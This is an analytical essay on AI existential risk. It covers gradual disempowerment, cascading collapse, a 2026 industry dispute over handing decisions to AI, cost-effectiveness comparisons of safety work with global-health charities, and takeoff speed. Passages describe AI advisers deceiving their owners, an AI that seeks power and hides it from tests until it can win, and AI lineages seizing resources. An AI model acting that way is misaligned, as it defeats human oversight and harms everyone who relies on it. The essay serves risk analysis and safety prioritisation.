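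A simple calculation shows why the build-up might go unnoticed. Suppose each failure causes *k* further failures on average. If *k* is below 1, a single shock leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) failures, including the first, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the average has no limit. A society could drift from 0.5 to 0.9 without any obvious disaster, and the next blackout would then lead to five times as many failures on average. Nobody knows the value of *k*, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

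The AI systems in the scenario have to automate far more work than they do now, but they don't have to outthink humanity or have aims of their own. The main danger comes from misuse, error and excessive dependence. Some of what the scenario requires already exists. In October 2026, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Cutting off power to three continents would be far harder.

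The least convincing part of the scenario is its claim that society might never recover. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but society recovered from it. Kasirzadeh also suggests a weaker hypothesis, about catastrophes rather than permanent ruin. It is easier to believe, and a collapse that killed tens of millions of people would still be well worth preventing.

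### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because economies and states can't function without them. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Rentier states, whose governments live off oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

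If AI did most of the work, every state could become more like a rentier state, taxing AI companies instead of workers and using machines to keep order. This would also make a coup easier, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on one. Each step could make sense to the people who took it, since companies and armies that kept people in charge might fall behind their rivals. All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

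Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has nobody left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading it anyway. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as an early example of culture that machines help to spread. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave like it. This is evidence that machines can pass on a pattern of behaviour, but Sydney did little harm, so it isn't evidence that the pattern would displace human culture.

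Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, so they would have less leverage if it cut the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 12%, workers as a whole earn twice as much as before. If labour's share falls to 3% instead, they earn half as much as before. Land and energy might also cost more because AI companies would be bidding for them.

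Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A likely reason is that cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable until too many workers are competing for too few of them. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that AI will eventually do every task. If people kept some essential jobs, wages might not collapse, and the people in those jobs could still strike.

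Full disempowerment therefore requires very capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that are more competitive than people in “almost all societal functions”, including companionship and political decisions. This is close to strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do by computer, as well or better. The requirement is slightly looser than that, because a machine could also compete by being slightly worse and much cheaper. Since the argument doesn't need a takeover, it should worry a reader who expects very capable AI but can't see how it would defeat an army. It has much less force for someone who thinks AI will remain a useful tool with many weaknesses, who has more reason to worry about Kasirzadeh's scenario.

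### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat society as far too passive. He says they model only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of control leads to further losses. But losses also provoke resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and industrial action by Hollywood writers. Many of the workers at risk are also highly skilled, which may help them organise.

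Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be “global and permanent”, because countries would respond differently. The European Union, with its strong protections for workers, might absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States. China's government could restrict AI for its own reasons. People who expect disempowerment may also act long before AI becomes powerful enough to displace them, and might prevent it. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect the technology.

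Jedlička is right that a forecast should account for resistance, but somewhat overstates how little the others allow for it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and a note discusses thresholds beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. In the calculation above, reforms that lowered *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the damage from a shock. Resistance could also make matters worse. Kasirzadeh describes citizens opposing surveillance and governments responding with more of it, and Jedlička, too, expects some of the conflict to be violent. The objection is therefore a reason to think people have a better chance of changing course, but it doesn't show that they will be safe.

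Kulveit and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict protests and shut them down. The Luddites' example partly supports them, since, as Jedlička concedes, the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Industrial workers gained much more later, through unions and elections, when factories and armies needed them. If gradual disempowerment removed that need, resistance would work best early, while employers and governments still depended on people. By the time the losses were obvious to everyone, a general strike might achieve very little.

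International competition could weaken resistance too. Christiano expected any state that stopped the process to fall behind economically and militarily. The strength of this pressure depends on how large an advantage AI provides. A country could afford to give up 2% of its income to keep people in charge of its courts, but it might not accept having a far weaker army than its rivals.

Jedlička criticises a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI keeps improving itself until it reaches a technological singularity. They assume no outside disruption except limited resources, so their model can't show whether public opposition would stop the process. Jedlička also cites a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026), who observed children with robots at home. Within days, the children had formed strong bonds with the robots and turned to them for security when their mothers were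 away, although the robots couldn't speak. This makes it more plausible that people will become attached to AI and defend it. But Jedlička points out that people often rebel when they feel something limits their freedom, so the same closeness might also lead people to oppose AI.

### Why owners and voters might not intervene

The owners of AI companies have the clearest power to intervene. They could presumably order their systems to stop, and they wouldn't want to lose control of their property. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more valuable shares and try to use their wealth to change the world. Their AI advisers only make them believe that they are succeeding. Voters could face a similar problem if politicians used AI to write laws that only seemed to help.

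This answer works only if the advisers deceive people, or at least tell them what they want to hear. If AI gave its owners honest and understandable advice, they could keep control while everyone else lost it. The result would be a small ruling class rather than the disempowerment of humanity, though it would still be bad for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even owners might lose control, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to supervise. Owners could use other AI systems as supervisors, but those systems would have to be trustworthy.

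One reader of Christiano's essay doubted that people would stay half in control for long. The reader argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose nearly all control. This seems a good reason to expect early losses to be reversible, so long as people notice them and AI still gives honest help. The argument is weaker for a later stage, when reversing course would mean shutting down systems that supply food and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss effectively irreversible because people would by then have no economic or political leverage. That is plausible for the extreme version of their scenario, but a society in which people only earned a smaller share of a growing economy would still have elections and courts, and might recover.

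### The November 2026 dispute

People might also give up control because they thought AI would decide better. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources in reporting on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that in “life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over”, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

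Amodei replied the same day that it was “absurd” to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up “legitimacy or self-determination”, and that Axios, which had published the story, stood by it. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that his reply centred on the difference between handing governance to AI, which he called “a terrible idea”, and letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view was “mixed”. He also thought limits might be necessary on AI that builds its successors.

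Amodei's rivals had already publicly supported human control. A few days earlier, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, “We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI,” after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the company's model Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, “I want people to have the agency over the future.” Like Amodei, he called a gradual handover a “terrible idea”.

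Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control “without actually doing anything different in their products”, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. All of these companies sell AI that does people's work, so each has a commercial reason to reassure the public while continuing to automate. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the industry has largely accepted that AI will displace people as the driving force of society. In an October lecture at Harvard, which became the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he called on people to reject this view. He said people in the industry share it because they think the change is inevitable, not because they all think it is good.

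None of the executives publicly defended letting AI govern. But Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks gives little protection against gradual disempowerment, which would happen mostly through AI completing tasks. A tax office could automate its audits, an army its patrols and a court its paperwork. None of these changes would put AI in charge of the government, but together they could leave a state with little need for its citizens.

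The dispute is also some evidence for Jedlička's view, because people were arguing about a handover before anyone had released a superintelligence. Politicians have joined in, including Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, “not to robots, not to agents”. Stronger evidence of resistance would be a company refusing to sell a profitable product because it displaced human judgement, or a law reserving certain jobs for people even where AI did them better.

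## How much of the value of safety work comes from takeover risk

Karnofsky's reasons for working on AI depend heavily on the risk of takeover. In the Cold Takes essay on how large AI populations could defeat humanity, he calls AI's social harms, such as unemployment and propaganda, real concerns. But if they were the biggest ones, he writes, “I'd probably still be focused on helping people in low-income countries today”, which he did for much of his career.

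He gives two reasons. Predictions often fail, so people can spend years preparing for a problem that never comes or turns out quite different. Civilisation also seems robust to him, since it survived world wars and a century of upheaval without coming very close to collapse. So if he is going to work on a speculative danger, he wants it to be one that could matter for billions of years.

His choice of career therefore depends on takeover, though not necessarily by a superintelligence. But he compares takeover only with fairly mild harms, and doesn't mention coups by people using AI or the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A reader could agree with him about unemployment and propaganda and still think one of these larger dangers justifies safety work.

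### An illustrative calculation

The value of a piece of safety work is a sum over the different ways the world might turn out:

*V* = Σ *p* × *L* × *s*

Here *p* is the probability of each kind of world, *L* is the expected loss in that world without the work, and *s* is the share of that loss the work prevents. Someone who rejects the takeover premise sets *p* to zero for takeover worlds but still counts the others.

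Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion. The figures below are made up to show how the parts combine.

| Kind of world | Probability | Expected loss | Share prevented | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take over | 0.3 | 800 million lives (a 10% chance of losing 8 billion) | 1% | 2.4 million |
| People could lose control gradually | 0.3 | 240 million lives (a 3% chance of losing 8 billion) | 1% | 720,000 |
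| AI stays a normal technology | 0.4 | 1 million lives | 5% | 20,000 |

The programme saves about 3.14 million lives in expectation, and 76% of them come from the takeover world. If a reader rules out takeover and moves its probability to the normal world, the expected total falls to about 0.76 million. If only the normal world is possible, it falls to 50,000.

To judge these totals, we need to know what else $1 billion could buy. GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its list, *Our Top Charities*, gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for mosquito nets. Those averages cover money spent from 2022 to 2024, and saving the next life will probably cost more. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),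 GiveWell has lowered its bar for grants from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, so a grant that only just qualifies now does a quarter less good per dollar than before. Coefficient Giving has lowered its own bar to a year of healthy life for $100. For a child who would live another 60 years, that comes to about $6,000.

A round figure of $5,000 is close enough here. At that price, $1 billion given to charity would save 200,000 lives.

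| Worlds considered possible | Cost per life saved by safety work | What would reverse the comparison with charity |
|---|---|---|
| All three | About $320 | The work prevents less than 0.06% of the loss in the takeover and gradual-loss worlds, instead of 1% |
| Gradual loss and normal | About $1,300 | The work prevents less than 0.23% of the gradual loss, or the chance of that disaster is below 0.7% |
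| Normal only | $20,000 | The work prevents more than 20% of the deaths, or AI would otherwise kill more than 4 million people |

So Karnofsky's preference for helping poor countries makes sense if AI stays a normal technology, but rejecting takeover risk alone doesn't justify it. In this example, reducing takeover risk accounts for three quarters of the programme's value. A donor who stopped believing in that risk should still fund the programme, because the remaining value is nearly four times that of the charity.

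Donors face this choice because global health can absorb very large sums. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million in its 2025 financial year and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. More than four million young children still die in low- and middle-income countries each year, mostly from preventable causes. In November, Reid (2026) announced far more money for the same kinds of programme in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, and noted that each further dollar does less as funding grows.

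Many high-quality studies have measured what mosquito nets do, but nobody has measured what share of an AI catastrophe a safety programme prevents. A cautious donor might therefore reasonably prefer a well-supported $5,000 per life to a guess of $1,300. The guess of $320 leaves more room for error, which is one practical reason takeover matters even when it doesn't decide the comparison.

### The inputs that matter most

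The example treats a gradual loss of control as though it killed everyone. But in the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay alive and well off and lose only their influence. If losing influence is a tenth as bad as death, the 720,000 lives in the table become the equivalent of 72,000. Without takeover, the programme would then save the equivalent of 107,000 lives at about $9,300 each, and the charity would be the better buy. For someone who rejects the takeover scenario, the value of safety work therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about how bad it would be to live comfortably in a society that people no longer control.

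The same doubt applies to takeover, since an AI that wanted to rule might keep people alive. But being enslaved or forcibly contained is much worse than losing influence, so the discount should be smaller.

The share of the loss that the work prevents is even harder to estimate. The estimate has to be for the next billion dollars, not the average for all the money spent so far, because researchers usually do the most promising work first. If each doubling of total spending on safety removes 5% of the remaining danger, and the world has already spent $10 billion, another billion would be about a seventh of a doubling and would remove 0.7%. If the world had already spent $100 billion, as it might when slow progress gives the field time to grow, the same billion would remove 0.07%, which is barely above the level at which charity would be a better use of the money, even with takeover included.

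Takeover's 76% share of the value also depends almost entirely on the assumption that disaster is 10% likely in the takeover world and 3% likely in the gradual-loss world. If both chances were 10%, each world would supply about half of the value. If people could prevent 4% of a gradual loss and only 1% of a takeover, gradual loss would matter more. The normal world could match the takeover world only if ordinary harms from AI killed 120 million people, which is more than most people who hold the normal technology view expect.

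### What people alive today should pay

All of these figures leave out future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also asks what people would pay purely to protect themselves. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies put on saving a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

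Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people, and many AI experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. He admits the comparison has many limits, and there is little sign that 4% was the right amount. Still, the response to Covid-19 suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid small risks of death.

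In Jones's full model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. The main version assumes that:

- the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the rest of an average person's life is worth 180 years of consumption;
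- future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. In 65% of them it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing.

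The runs with no spending help show how far the model depends on takeover. Jones's rough rule is that spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main version, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

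In the normal world from the earlier example, AI kills a million people out of 8 billion, so the average person's risk is about 0.0125%. Jones's rule then gives roughly 0.04, far below the 1 needed to justify any spending. The rule reaches 1 when the risk of death is about 0.3%. So the model supports heavy spending to reduce a small chance of extinction, but not to prevent harms the size of those in the normal world. The model doesn't require a takeover, because Jones also considers people who use AI to design a virus deadlier than smallpox.

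Jones's conclusion is about spending by whole countries, so it doesn't show that a donor should choose AI safety over mosquito nets. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so under his main assumptions a $1 billion programme would remove about 0.001% of the total risk, some 800 times less than the 1% in the earlier example. In the takeover and gradual-loss worlds, this would save about 3,700 lives at roughly $270,000 each. That is an excellent price for a government that values a life at $10 million, but a terrible one for a donor who could save a life for $5,000. His assumption may be too pessimistic about early spending, since the first researchers on a problem can often find something cheap and useful. Still, whether the programme removes 0.001% or 1% of the risk matters more than whether takeover is possible.

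Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the danger, even at the very low risk that they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. No available programme can guarantee safety, however, and the result doesn't show how much safety a given amount of spending would buy.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that models such as Jones's assume that misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. Economists can calculate how much avoiding a 1% risk is worth, but they need evidence about AI to know whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

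Even so, the models weaken the common objection that AI safety matters only to people who care about the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They argue that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, implies that people should reduce the risk of extinction even if this requires extreme sacrifices, and that a democratic government could not adopt such a policy.

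### Future generations

Jones also tries giving future people a little weight. If they count as much as one more generation of today's size, each with a whole life ahead, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Longtermists would count many more generations.

This makes takeover relatively more important only if people could recover from a gradual loss of control. Suppose an irreversible disaster takes ten future lives for every present one. If both takeover and gradual loss are irreversible, both become eleven times as bad, and takeover still accounts for about 77% of the value of safety work. If people could eventually recover from a gradual loss, only takeover becomes worse, and its share rises to 97%. A longtermist who thinks societies usually correct their mistakes therefore has good reason to concentrate on takeover.

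Lock-in is an outcome that nobody can later undo. Past tyrannies have ended because rulers died, their heirs wanted something different, officials changed sides or foreign armies invaded. AI could remove several of these causes. Software doesn't age, it can copy its goals exactly, and copies can check one another for changes. A loyal AI police force could keep enforcing a ruler's rules long after the ruler's death. The AI might not need to take over or be superintelligent, though it would have to be very reliable.

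MacAskill and Moorhouse include value lock-in among the challenges they expect rapid AI progress to create. They reject the view that failing at alignment means permanent disempowerment and succeeding means AI will solve every other problem. Aligned AI might arrive too late to help with some decisions. For example, agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will have the most. Early rules about who owns resources in space or what rights digital minds have could also last a very long time. These concerns give safety work value beyond preventing takeover, but most of them depend on very fast AI progress, so they will not persuade someone who expects decades of ordinary change.

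Lock-in also bears on Garfinkel's point that work on an important technology matters only if people can steer it (in the formula, *s* must be above zero). Even when people can change something, the effect may not last. If the benefit of a good law fades by 5% a year, as later governments amend it and companies find ways around it, its total benefit is only 20 times its first-year benefit, however long humanity survives. A locked-in effect doesn't fade. The long-term case for safety work therefore needs some reason to think the present is unusually decisive, and takeover is the clearest one because it would end people's ability to change their minds.

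A different difficulty, raised by Thorstad, is that removing any one danger is worth less when the world is more dangerous. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. It can then expect to survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. Removing all of this century's risk adds one century in both cases, because the later dangers remain. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk adds a full century when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. People who believe that humanity faces many grave threats should therefore expect less value from removing one of them.

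The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries. Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that we may live in such a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to face great danger but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Civilisation has already lasted for thousands of years, as Karnofsky notes, so natural disasters are unlikely to keep the later risk high, and the main threat would be new technology.

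If superintelligence could not take over the world, the longtermist case for safety work would lose more than the takeover risk itself. Many people expect safely aligned superintelligence to end the time of perils by preventing wars and pandemics, but this assumes an AI with enormous power over the world. Someone who doubts that AI could ever have that much power should also doubt that it will make the future so safe. They would then need another reason to think that preventing one disaster now protects millions of years.

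### Acting as if the premise holds

Some people who are unsure whether AI takeover will be possible think they should plan as if it will be, because their efforts matter most in that case. Similarly, if a bridge contract can succeed only when the opponent on the left holds the king, a good player assumes that this opponent has it.

The example gives this argument some support. The programme would save 8 million lives if the takeover world were certain and 50,000 if the normal world were certain. Suppose a researcher must choose between a project that helps only against takeover and one that helps only with ordinary harms, and each is as effective as the programme in the world it targets. The takeover project is better if the takeover world is more than 1/160 as likely as the normal one.

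Acting as if takeover is possible is a way to choose between projects, but it doesn't make either one more valuable. The 8 million lives still have to be multiplied by the probability that takeover is possible. If that probability is 0.1%, the project would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. It would do more good than the charity only if the probability were above 2.5%. Most people who take AI risk seriously would put the probability higher than that, but a confident sceptic wouldn't, and telling the sceptic to act as if takeover were possible gives them no reason to raise their estimate.

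Extra assumptions make the problem worse. A researcher might also assume that takeoff will be fast, and that methods developed on today's models will still work on superintelligence, because the project would be useless otherwise. If the three assumptions are independent and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 2.7%. The researcher could feel at every step that they were focusing on the case that mattered, and still end up with a project hardly better than the charity.

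It may also be false that effort matters most if takeover is possible. If superintelligence arrived within months and alignment were extremely hard, the same programme might prevent 0.01% of the loss instead of 1%. It would then save 80,000 lives if takeover were possible, only slightly more than in the normal world. People could also do useful work in the worlds they ignore, whereas a bridge player gives up nothing by ignoring the deals in which the contract must fail.

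### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic in return. Even if the chance that this is true is one in a trillion, the expected benefit is a thousand lives. Hardly anyone thinks you should hand over the wallet. Critics see the same mistake in arguments that multiply a tiny chance of preventing an AI takeover by an enormous number of future people.

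The comparison doesn't fit most estimates of the danger itself. Christiano's one-year estimate for takeover is about 10%, and Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates may be wrong, but they are ordinary probabilities, like those a doctor might give for a serious operation.

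One person's chance of making the difference is much smaller. In the example, the whole $1 billion programme has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing a takeover disaster, so a researcher who costs $100,000 a year has about a 1 in 33 million chance. But people routinely act on small chances like this when they add up to something large, such as when voting in a national election. This differs from the mugging because 10,000 researchers together have a realistic chance of achieving something, whereas giving the stranger 10,000 wallets would be no more sensible than giving one.

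The objection is much stronger against someone who thinks there is a one in a billion chance that takeover is possible, and still recommends safety work because trillions of people might live in the future. Nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from one in a trillion with the evidence available, so the recommendation would depend entirely on a number they couldn't check. The case for safety work is stronger when the work looks worthwhile for people alive today.

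### Work that is useless or harmful if the premise is false

Some safety work is useful only if takeover is possible. Suppose a specialised programme prevents 1.5% of the loss from takeover and does nothing else, while the general programme in the example prevents 1% and also helps in the other two worlds. With a 30% chance that takeover is possible, the specialised programme saves 3.6 million lives in expectation and the general one saves 3.14 million. If that chance is below about 19%, and the remaining probability goes to the normal world, the general programme saves more. So people who are moderately sceptical of takeover can have good reason to support safety work but want a different mix of it.

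Harm is a more serious problem than waste, and its most likely cause is delay. Suppose the programme persuades governments to postpone advanced AI by a year, and that AI would have saved a million lives in that year by improving medicine. If all three worlds are possible, the programme saves 2.14 million lives on balance. If takeover is ruled out, it causes about 245,000 more deaths than it prevents. This is the clearest example of the work doing good or harm depending on whether takeover is possible.

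Better health may also be the benefit that people would most regret postponing. In an earlier model, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, faster economic growth outweighs existential risk in that model only if people expect to live much longer or still get a lot of satisfaction from extra wealth as they become richer. The wealth could also matter a great deal to the very poor. Coefficient Giving generally expects that advanced AI could reduce the need for health and development aid by making the world much richer, if people manage it safely.

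Alignment research usually has the opposite effect on timing. An aligned AI is easier to sell, so companies may release it sooner and give it more responsibility. This is mostly a benefit if AI stays a normal technology, but it could be dangerous if takeover is possible, because a company that has seen a method work well on today's systems might trust a more capable system on which the method fails.

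## What changes if progress is gradual

An AI that could take over the world in 2046 would be as dangerous as one that could do so in 2028, but people would have 18 more years to prepare. The extra time should make safety work as a whole more likely to succeed. It might also make any one person's early contribution less important, because so many others would join later.

Suppose that before a dangerous system arrives, researchers would do 5,000 person-years of safety work if progress is fast and 200,000 if it is slow. If every person-year helps equally, one done today is 40 times as large a share of the total in the fast case. A researcher should then plan for fast progress unless its probability is below about 2.4%. But person-years may not all help equally, because early researchers may be able to do things that later ones can't or won't.

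### What companies would do anyway

Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the speed of takeoff changes what safety work involves. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about takeover will do most of the alignment research. They can pick a technical problem that needs solving and work on it.

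If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe. Companies will work on these problems for their own reasons, with far more people than the early researchers had. Early researchers add value only where companies will do too little because the companies aren't cautious enough or don't plan far enough ahead. To choose a project, researchers therefore need to predict which problems will be obvious to whom, and when.

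Shlegeris gave the example of how he changed his mind about his colleagues' work. Alignment researchers had proposed training AI on inputs designed to make it fail, using existing AI to help people evaluate new AI, and having AIs debate each other. He came to think that companies would obviously try the simple versions of these ideas, and that the researchers had mainly worked out how far the methods could go. He later stood by the essay and added that safety researchers often do much worse work because they don't think about this enough.

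One reader doubted that the companies' work would help much. Engineers might make a self-driving car behave well most of the time with 1,001 separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, none of which would help align a more general system. This seems too pessimistic about methods that companies apply to every model they train, but it is a fair warning against counting all commercial reliability work as progress on alignment.

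### Hidden problems and slow research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that problems would show up early in a slow takeoff, but he didn't think takeover risk would become more obvious. Companies train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards answers that look good to the raters. Training therefore removes the problems people notice and leaves the ones they can't see. If Wentworth is right, slower progress won't lead companies to solve the hardest part of alignment themselves, and researchers should work on much the same problems whether progress is fast or slow.

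Another participant argued that most machine-learning researchers could tell that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way people disliked, and that they would notice similar faults in widely used AI. Wentworth replied that this was why Facebook had changed the feed, and that the faults to worry about are those nobody traces back to the algorithm. This is a good objection to the idea that companies will fix everything in time, but Shlegeris also wanted early researchers to look for hidden problems of this kind. The disagreement is mostly about how much the companies will miss.

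Another reply was that research takes calendar time as well as people. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the necessary research takes *N* + 1, research that starts when takeoff does will finish too late, even if *N* is large. For example, a problem might require eight year-long experiments, each depending on the one before. A thousand researchers who joined at the start of a five-year takeoff couldn't finish them in time, but ten who had begun four years earlier could.

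People also need time to accept an idea. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general agreement, and every developer of powerful AI would have to understand and apply the safety methods. One reader countered that bias in machine learning had become a consensus concern in about five years. The reply was that agreeing a problem exists is much easier than agreeing on standard, legally required methods like those for building bridges.

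Starting early is less clearly useful for policy. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that AI might change society so much during a slow takeoff that early work on laws and institutions would be irrelevant by the time it was needed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further and argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. That is plausible for any work that depends on studying the dangerous systems or closely related ones, but less plausible for research that requires a long chain of experiments.

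### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

Getting through takeoff might not be enough for humanity to survive in the long run. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raymond Arnold assumes for the sake of argument that the early superintelligences are fairly nice, experiments on weaker systems are informative, and defences catch dangerous AIs as they appear, but that alignment is not fully solved. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would still die out within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

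The cause would be natural selection among AIs. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so there would be many lineages, and at least one would probably try to gather as many resources as it could. Suppose it starts with a millionth of what everyone else has and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else's double every two years. It would catch up in about 40 years. Earth might have special protection at first, but that would last only as long as the most powerful AIs wanted it to.

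Arnold illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a video game in which a stranded player builds factories on a planet with native creatures. Arnold tried hard not to harm them, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies, and he couldn't help thinking that it would be convenient if the colony weren't there. A game is weak evidence, but he also mentions real cases, such as the United States taking land from Native Americans.

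Superintelligent AIs might see this coming and agree to prevent it. Arnold accepts that this would solve the problem if AIs that still care about such things hold most of the power when they act. In the example above, the fast-growing lineage would have only about a thousandth as much as everyone else after 20 years, so the others would have plenty of time to stop it if they noticed and could agree. Arnold replies that AIs could go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change in even one year. He says he is very uncertain, and his argument assumes that there is superintelligence and no dominant authority.

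One reader who hopes to deal with problems as they arise compared the situation to seeing the first industrial steam engines in 1712, when nobody could have foreseen all their consequences. In that reader's view, trying to plan for everything might only make the task harder. But if Arnold is right, gradual progress leaves early researchers with an important job, because few companies have a commercial reason to ask what their AI's successors will value in 50 years.

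### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from failures, as when investigators find the cause of a plane crash and manufacturers change the design. This works because people can still make corrections after a crash, whereas nobody could correct a takeover. People would have to prevent a takeover the first time an AI was capable of one, which researchers call the first critical try. Like the rebels in Karnofsky's comparison, an AI that wanted power might wait until it could win, so some failures might not appear in earlier tests.

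If a million test runs included no attempt to seize power, we could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the chance of an attempt was below about three in a million per run, provided that future runs resembled past ones. The first system that could succeed would not meet that condition, because every earlier run involved a system that would have failed.

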